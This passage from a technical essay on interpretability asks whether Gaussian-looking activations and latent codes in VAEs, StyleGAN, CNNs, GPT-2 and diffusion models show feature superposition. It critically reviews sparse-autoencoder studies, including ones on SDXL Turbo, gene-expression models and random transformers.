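A VAE can therefore combine sparse features with codes close to the prior, and an example suggests that its objective encourages this. Suppose a VAE has 512 coordinates, each with variance 1 in the sampled codes, and the encoder always adds noise with σ = 0.1. The KL formula gives an average penalty of −log 0.1 = 2.30 nats per coordinate, or 1,179 in total, whatever the code represents. By the earlier decomposition, this total is the code's information about the image plus the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Since the total is fixed, a code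 that matches the prior better carries more information about the image.

If the code contains 512 sparse features, each present 1 per cent of the time, it carries only about 52 nats of information, and the other 1,127 nats come from the mismatch between the code's distribution and the prior. Rotating the code makes each coordinate look more Gaussian but doesn't change either number, because the prior and the noise are the same in every direction.

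If the code contains 10,000 equally sparse features with random directions, the mismatch falls to between about 310 and 870 nats. The lower figure applies if the noisy code is enough to identify exactly which features are active, and the higher one if it gives no information about which are active. The code then carries information in the same range, at least six times as much as before, for the same penalty.

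The strongest version of the footnote's idea that I can reconstruct from the VAE objective is that, with linear sparse features and fixed noise, superposition uses the penalty more efficiently than giving each feature its own dimension. But the objective rewards informative codes whether or not they use superposition. A code with 512 independent Gaussian features, for properties such as position or lighting, would have no mismatch and carry the full 1,179 nats.

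The encoder can also vary its noise from image to image. It could represent a sparse yes-or-no feature by a threshold, spreading the codes for "absent" over most of the Gaussian and placing those for "present" in one tail. If the tail held 1 per cent of the probability and the encoder's clouds fit these regions exactly, the average penalty would be 0.056 nats, all of it information about whether the feature is present. The encoder's Gaussian clouds can only approximate this arrangement, but it shows that a VAE can include sparse features with little penalty and without overlapping their directions.

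Even where superposition lowers the penalty, the decoder has to separate the overlapping features, and any mistakes increase the reconstruction error. The balance between the penalty and the reconstruction error depends on the data and the architecture as well as the shape of the prior.

### Other reasons for a Gaussian shape

Random weights can make activations look Gaussian before a network has learned any features. If each unit in an untrained layer computes Σ wⱼxⱼ, with independent Gaussian weights wⱼ, then for any fixed input x the values across units follow a Gaussian with variance proportional to ‖x‖². A histogram that pools many units may therefore reflect the weights more than the features.

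The distribution of one unit's activations across many inputs is different, because the unit's weights stay fixed and the data determines the shape. *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (2026) proves that even with random weights, some quantities computed from a network's entire output have Gaussian limits in some regimes and non-Gaussian limits in others.

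High-dimensional data can also have nearly Gaussian projections without containing sparse features. For example, if each input consists of 512 independent coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, their equally weighted sum has an excess kurtosis of −2/512, or about −0.004. Every coordinate is always active, but the projection looks more Gaussian than any of the sparse examples above.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses this approximation. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The paper treats projections of the activations as Gaussian to derive a formula for how many of the autoencoder's units can never switch on at the start of training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, predicted and actual failure rates had rank correlations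 of 0.82 and 0.89 for two kinds of failure.

These correlations are weak evidence that the projections are Gaussian, because the formula depends on the activations only through the ratio of their mean to their spread, and any formula that rises with this ratio would rank the layers in the same order. The formula's errors are more informative. On some layers it predicted too many failures because the activations had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and their extreme values occasionally switched on units predicted to be dead.

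In a VAE, sampling noise alone can make activations look Gaussian. The sampled values of an unused coordinate are pure noise, so they are exactly Gaussian. The encoder's means for that coordinate are all zero, so plotting the means instead of the samples would reveal that it is unused.

Correlations between features have the opposite effect and can prevent a sum from becoming Gaussian. Suppose 10,000 features form 100 groups, and the features in each group switch on together 1 per cent of the time. Each group then behaves like a single sparse feature, so an equal sum of all 10,000 has an excess kurtosis of 3.0, compared with 0.03 if the features were independent. If features change strength together, their sum may never become Gaussian, however many there are. For example, if every feature is twice as strong in high-contrast images as in the others, and half the images have high contrast,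 the excess kurtosis never falls below 1.08.

Features in trained networks are extensively correlated, and some control whether others are active. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its method for estimating how many features a network represents, because the method assumes that features contribute independently.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlated features in a case where the true features are known. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of a large text collection, and trained small autoencoders to compress these lists into far fewer dimensions. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, and the directions for the months formed a circle. The overlap helped the autoencoders use "December" to reconstruct "Christmas", whereas in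 the standard toy models overlap is noise that the ReLU has to remove.

When related words occur together and their directions overlap, their contributions reinforce each other instead of averaging out. The sum then behaves as if it had fewer independent terms, so its tails can stay heavy even though the network represents many more features than it has dimensions.

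## What do measured activations and sparse autoencoders show?

Activations measured in several kinds of trained network have distributions that range from nearly Gaussian to very long-tailed. The results differ partly because some measurements are taken before the nonlinearity and others after it. If a unit's weighted sum follows N(0, 1), and a leaky ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2, the output has an excess kurtosis of about 1.5. This is close to the 1.7 for the previous section's code with 512 sparse features, even though this unit has no sparse features.

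### Before StyleGAN's last activation function

A leaky ReLU of this kind is the last step of the mapping network that turns z into w. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, found that the coordinates of w had highly irregular distributions. They then reversed the last step, coordinate by coordinate:

v = w if w ≥ 0, and v = 5w if w < 0

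This gives the weighted sums that the mapping network computes just before the leaky ReLU. Histograms of single coordinates of v looked Gaussian, and so did plots of pairs, so Wulff and Torralba described the distribution with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. They did not run a formal test of normality, and pairs of coordinates can look Gaussian even when the whole code isn't. A stricter check would use the quantity

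(v − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v − μ)

If the codes were jointly Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean would have the same distribution as the squared norm of a standard Gaussian code. Wulff and Torralba use this distance as a penalty but do not report its distribution.

The penalty helps to find the code behind a given image. With generated faces, whose true codes are known, the penalty reduced the average distance between the recovered w and the true one from 18.0 units to 3.1. For churches, the distance fell from 37.7 to 15.7. With real photographs, the penalty made the reconstructions somewhat less accurate but improved the images halfway between two recovered codes. In 1,388 comparisons, 22 people judged the version with the penalty more realistic 70 per cent of the time. The Gaussian is therefore a useful summary of where the codes lie, but the only alternative tested was no penalty,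 so another distribution might have worked as well.

The Gaussian shape is weak evidence of superposition, because StyleGAN's input already has nearly Gaussian projections. Any linear map of a Gaussian code is Gaussian, so v would look Gaussian if the mapping network were close to linear, however many features v represented. The central limit theorem could also explain the shape without requiring more features than dimensions, because each coordinate of v is a weighted sum of many units in the previous layer.

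The transformation also turns a fixed step in v into different steps in w for different codes. Adding αn to v changes each coordinate of w by αnᵢ if that coordinate is positive and by 0.2αnᵢ if it is negative, as long as no coordinate changes sign. An attribute that is exactly linear in one space will therefore generally not be exactly linear in the other.

Wulff and Torralba applied PCA to v, but did not compare attribute directions in the two spaces. The codes of visibly flawed images had unusually large values along the leading components, although these codes were still plausible samples from the Gaussian. Compressing those values removed many of the flaws. This fits the earlier finding that long edits along a single direction distort the image.

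### Language models and image classifiers

*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, examines the residual stream of GPT-2 models. The residual stream is the running total to which each block of a transformer adds its output, so its values are sums rather than direct outputs of an activation function. In GPT-2 medium, histograms taken after the attention step in blocks 0 and 10 looked nearly Gaussian, apart from a few extreme outliers. The post attributes this shape to the central limit theorem. The outliers occurred in the same few coordinates across words and blocks, and setting them to zero strongly affected the model's error.

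Readers of the post disputed the shape of the distribution. One fitted curves to the published plots and found that exponential decay matched them better than a Gaussian. Another, who had measured activations in unpublished work, put the tails between e^(−x²) and e^(−x), usually closer to the second, and suggested a logistic distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 1.2. A logistic distribution looks much like a Gaussian near the centre, but values more than five standard deviations from the mean are about 400 times as common as in a Gaussian. This difference is hard to see in an ordinary histogram, and the post contains no formal test.

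The same reader guessed that random directions would look more Gaussian, and had often found two peaks or strong skew along directions chosen for sparsity. This agrees with the previous section's calculation for overlapping features. But a third reader pointed out that a mixture of many Gaussians, one for each kind of input, would also have wide tails, even without superposition.

Conjecture's results for weights show that a pooled histogram can hide a lot of structure. GPT-2's weights also look Gaussian when pooled, but the singular values of its weight matrices follow a power law, which independent Gaussian weights would not produce.

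In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) found that activations in image classifiers have long tails rather than a Gaussian distribution. They measured three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19) at several depths on four image datasets. For each unit, they fitted five standard distributions to the non-zero values, which suggests they measured activations after the ReLU. The Gaussian fitted very poorly everywhere after the first layer. The gamma and Weibull distributions fitted best.

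For a Weibull distribution, the probability of exceeding x is exp(−(θx)^k). With k = 2, the tail falls off about as fast as a Gaussian's. With k = 1 it is exponential, and with k below 1 it is longer. Chapman and Farvardin report that the "tail parameter" for the top 1 per cent of values grows with depth and eventually passes 1, which they classify as long-tailed. Their thresholds make sense if this parameter is 1/k. They label it θ in their formula, but θ only sets the scale, not the tail's shape, so this looks like a notation error.

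The ReLU could explain some of the difference from GPT-2. Suppose a unit's weighted sum follows N(−2, 1), so only 2.3 per cent of inputs activate it. Of the positive values, 27 per cent exceed 0.5 and 5.9 per cent exceed 1. An exponential distribution with the same share above 0.5 would have 7.5 per cent above 1. Exactly Gaussian weighted sums can therefore look almost exponential after a ReLU. But they cannot produce a tail longer than exponential, so the results for the deeper layers are evidence against Gaussian weighted sums in these networks.

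Chapman and Farvardin reject the central limit theorem as an explanation for these activations, because repeated summing should make later layers more Gaussian and they found that later layers were less so. This rules out a sum of many independent contributions of similar size, but not superposition. They also found that pairs of units were nearly unrelated at ordinary values but tended to reach very high values together. Such dependence can keep a sum from becoming Gaussian, as in the previous section's examples.

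The classifiers' performance also depends most on the tails, where a Gaussian approximation is least accurate. Removing the highest activations destroyed ResNet-18's accuracy, while removing low ones did little harm.

### One Gaussian space for encoders and generators?

Tasker and colleagues propose that a single standard Gaussian space, the Universal Normal Embedding, underlies both image encoders and image generators. In this space, hyperplanes separate the images that have an attribute from those that don't. The codes of each model i are a noisy linear view of a point Z in the shared space:

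Ẑᵢ = CᵢZ + εᵢ

Cᵢ is a matrix specific to the model, and εᵢ is noise. To test the idea, Tasker and colleagues computed codes for 19,867 CelebA photographs with eight models. Five were vision encoders, which turn an image into 512 or 768 numbers. Four of these were versions of CLIP, which learns from images with captions, and the fifth was DINOv3, which learns from images alone. The other three were diffusion models from the Stable Diffusion family. For these, the code is a set of 16,384 noise values from which the model would regenerate the photograph, found by running the denoising process backwards.

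They projected the codes of 250 photographs onto a random direction, used the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the result was consistent with a Gaussian, and repeated this 5,000 times for each model. The table shows the percentage of projections that passed. Gaussian data would pass about 95 per cent of the time.

| Codes | Passed |
|---|---|
| Three diffusion models | 95.6 to 96.0 |
| Four versions of CLIP | 89.5 to 92.2 |
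| DINOv3 | 84.5 |
| Comparison: uniform distribution in five dimensions | 76.1 |
| Comparison: two-peaked mixture of Gaussians | 15.9 |

The result for diffusion models is expected, because they are trained to turn Gaussian noise into images. For the encoders, the test is too weak to establish a Gaussian shape. Even a five-dimensional cube passes 76 per cent of the time, and a cube in 512 dimensions would be much harder to detect. Its projections onto random directions have an average excess kurtosis of about −0.007, which would take about two million samples to distinguish from zero. With 250 samples, the standard error is 0.3. The encoders' pass rates are still clearly below 95 per cent, so the test does detect a departure from a Gaussian.

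Tasker and colleagues trained linear classifiers for CelebA's 40 attribute labels on 15,893 photographs and tested them on the other 3,974. Classifiers trained on the diffusion noise were only slightly less accurate than those trained on the encoders' codes, and both were much more accurate than classifiers trained on raw pixels. Tasker and colleagues also fitted linear maps from the noise to the encoders' spaces and applied the classifiers already trained there to the mapped codes. Accuracy dropped by at most 0.23 percentage points. The mapped codes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real codes from one version of CLIP and 0.55 with those from DINOv3.

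These figures need baselines. If the accuracies are averages over all 40 labels, rare attributes inflate them, as in the VAE studies. A map that ignored the noise and always returned the average face code would also have a positive cosine similarity, because the codes of different faces are similar.

Starting from photographs adds another uncertainty, because a classifier could be detecting traces of the photograph that an imperfect inversion left in the noise. InterFaceGAN avoided this problem by drawing the codes first and generating the images from them. Tasker and colleagues' edits partly reduce this concern, because moving the noise along a classifier's weights changed smiles, age and gender in the regenerated images. Stronger edits made the images more similar to the attribute's name, as measured by CLIP.

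Tasker and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect linear directions. If an attribute y and a code z are jointly Gaussian, the expected value of y given z is exactly w·z + b. But assuming this means assuming most of the linearity the argument is meant to explain, because y and z can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. For example, if y equals z₁ when z₂ lies between −0.67 and 0.67, and −z₁ otherwise, then y has a standard Gaussian distribution and the code determines it completely, yet its correlation with every weighted sum of the coordinates is zero.

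All three generators in the study are diffusion models, so the evidence about GANs and VAEs still comes from the linear maps between models described earlier.

### Searching for features with sparse autoencoders

Since a histogram can't reveal how many features a network represents, researchers also try to recover the feature directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h and computes a strength for each of many candidate features, s = ReLU(Wh + b). It then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions fᵢ:

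ĥ = Σ sᵢfᵢ + c

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ sᵢ, where the second term keeps most strengths at zero. Some versions instead keep only the k largest strengths. The researcher chooses the number of directions, usually several times the number of dimensions, so finding more directions than dimensions is not evidence of superposition.

A sparse autoencoder would find no features in a GAN's input codes, because exactly Gaussian codes have the same distribution after any rotation. The same is nearly true of StyleGAN's v if its distribution is as close to Gaussian as it looks, apart from differences in variance that PCA already captures. A useful search would have to examine the generator's later layers. There seems to be no published study that trains sparse autoencoders on GANs or on the codes of image VAEs, although a more thorough search might find one. The closest work on GANs, such as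 *GAN Dissection* and the StyleSpace analysis, examines individual units instead.

Work on audio studies models closer to VAEs. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the codes of audio autoencoders, then fits linear maps from their features to pitch, amplitude and a simple measure of timbre. These maps can combine many features, so they can succeed even if a property has no feature of its own.

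### A test with known factors

*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) uses simulated counts of active genes in single cells to check whether sparse autoencoders recover the right features. The simulation starts with hidden variables X that stand for core biological programs. Differences between laboratory batches turn X into X′, and cell type turns X′ into X″, which directly determines the observed counts. Schuster trained ordinary autoencoders on the counts and sparse autoencoders on the resulting codes.

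Individual features matched the counts and X″ almost perfectly, but no single feature represented an original variable in X. The codes themselves account for some of this failure, because even a linear regression on all their coordinates recovered X less well than it recovered any other variable. For known variables, the sparse autoencoders had no significant advantage over PCA and two similar methods. The sparse autoencoders tended to find the variables closest to the data, which are not necessarily the ones a person would call the underlying factors.

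Schuster then applied the method to multiDGD, a generative model of gene activity whose codes have 20 numbers each. A sparse autoencoder with 10,000 candidate features used 5,318 of them on bone marrow cells, with an average of 186 active in each cell. Twenty independent directions are enough to write any 20-number code exactly, so there are many ways to write the same code as a sum of 186 features. The compressed sensing guarantees in the previous section require fewer active features than dimensions, so they don't apply. The decomposition may be useful, but it can't establish that the model stores thousands of sparse features in superposition.

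Some features did have recognisable effects. Strengthening one in red blood cell precursors changed the predicted activity of genes involved in gas transport and ion balance. An automated procedure also linked 82 per cent of the active features to at least one entry in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. The average feature had 95 links, so they are not very specific. Schuster found links to 2,499 entries and accepted any with a p-value below 0.01. Testing that many entries would produce about 25 matches per feature by chance, unless the p-values were adjusted for the number of tests.

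### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

The strongest evidence from image generators comes from diffusion models. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that can produce an image in one denoising step. For 1.5 million prompts, they recorded what each of four of the model's 11 transformer blocks added to the image's internal representation. Each block adds a vector of 1,280 numbers at each position in a 16 by 16 grid. Their main sparse autoencoders rebuild each vector from 160 directions chosen from a set of 5,120.

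They edit an image by adding a multiple of one direction at chosen positions while the model generates it. An edit can therefore change one object and leave the background unchanged, which a single direction in a GAN's input code cannot specify.

To measure the effects, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". They outlined the pig and the bunny automatically, found the features that differed most between the outlined areas, and transferred those features from one image to the other. They then measured how much the image had changed and how well it matched the other prompt. For a given amount of change, sparse autoencoder features gave a better match than individual neurons in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object,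 where the edit often moved the object instead of removing it.

They also tried a simpler method that transfers everything the block adds, without dividing it into features. It did worse in the same eight categories but was still highly effective. The two methods become almost the same edit as more features are transferred, because the features add up to nearly the whole vector. Edits that transfer only a few features are therefore better evidence that single directions have specific effects.

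Surkov and colleagues trained the directions only on single-step generation, but the directions also worked without retraining when SDXL Turbo used four steps and in the original SDXL model. This makes it less likely that they depend on a peculiarity of the training setup.

### Models with sparse codes

Developers can also make the latent code itself sparse, so that most coordinates are zero for any one image. Unlike a standard Gaussian, a sparse distribution has preferred axes. Suppose two independent coordinates are each non-zero in 10 per cent of codes, so that both are non-zero in 1 per cent. After a 45-degree rotation, both are non-zero in 19 per cent, so the rotated code no longer fits the prior. Training with such a prior therefore favours giving each sparse feature its own coordinate, if there are enough coordinates.

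Variational Sparse Coding, a method by Tonolini and colleagues, adds sparse coding to a VAE's encoder. The survey *Comprehensive Exploration of Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) reports promising results for it on pictures of clothing, CelebA faces and motion-sensor data, but gives no figures. In *Learning Sparse Latent Representations for Generator Model* (2022), changing one active latent coordinate added or removed glasses or a smile in CelebA faces. When the same kind of model learned 30-coordinate codes for pictures of clothing, items in the same category tended to use the same coordinates.

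These results suggest that sparse codes can put some attributes on single coordinates, though the evidence for faces again consists of pictures. They don't show whether a Gaussian prior causes superposition. A direct test of Elhage and colleagues' footnote would be to train the same architecture on the same data with each kind of prior, then compare how much the feature directions overlap.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

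A sparse autoencoder can also find apparently meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also tested versions of each model with random weights. One was the model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input and output.

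They scored the features with a common automated procedure. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and explains what the feature responds to. A language model then uses only this explanation to judge whether the words marked in other passages are the ones that activated the feature. A good score means the explanation predicts the feature's behaviour.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The sparse autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of both versions with similar accuracy in many settings. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, the scores fell almost to chance, so not every input produces high scores. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in smaller models.

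But the features themselves differed. In random networks, most features in every layer responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The standard scores did not reflect this difference because an explanation such as "responds to the word *cat*" is easy to verify. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned, but they do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

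One possible reason is that the input already contains superposition and random layers preserve it. If an input is a sum of feature directions, x = Dz with z sparse, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is also a sum of directions with the same sparse strengths. A random network can also create sparse structure itself. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian vectors through a small untrained network, sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs contained superposed features.

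That second result matters for GANs, whose inputs are Gaussian. An untrained generator's hidden layers might already appear to contain sparse features, so anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder on a GAN would need to repeat the analysis on a copy with random weights. But the results from language may not carry over to images. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers in which sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are often tied to rare words, which are sparse before any network processes them.

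This problem affects editing experiments, such as those on SDXL Turbo, less because an untrained generator doesn't produce recognisable images to edit. A suitable control is to add random vectors of the same length to the same activations, as Voynov and Babenko did with a GAN's input codes.
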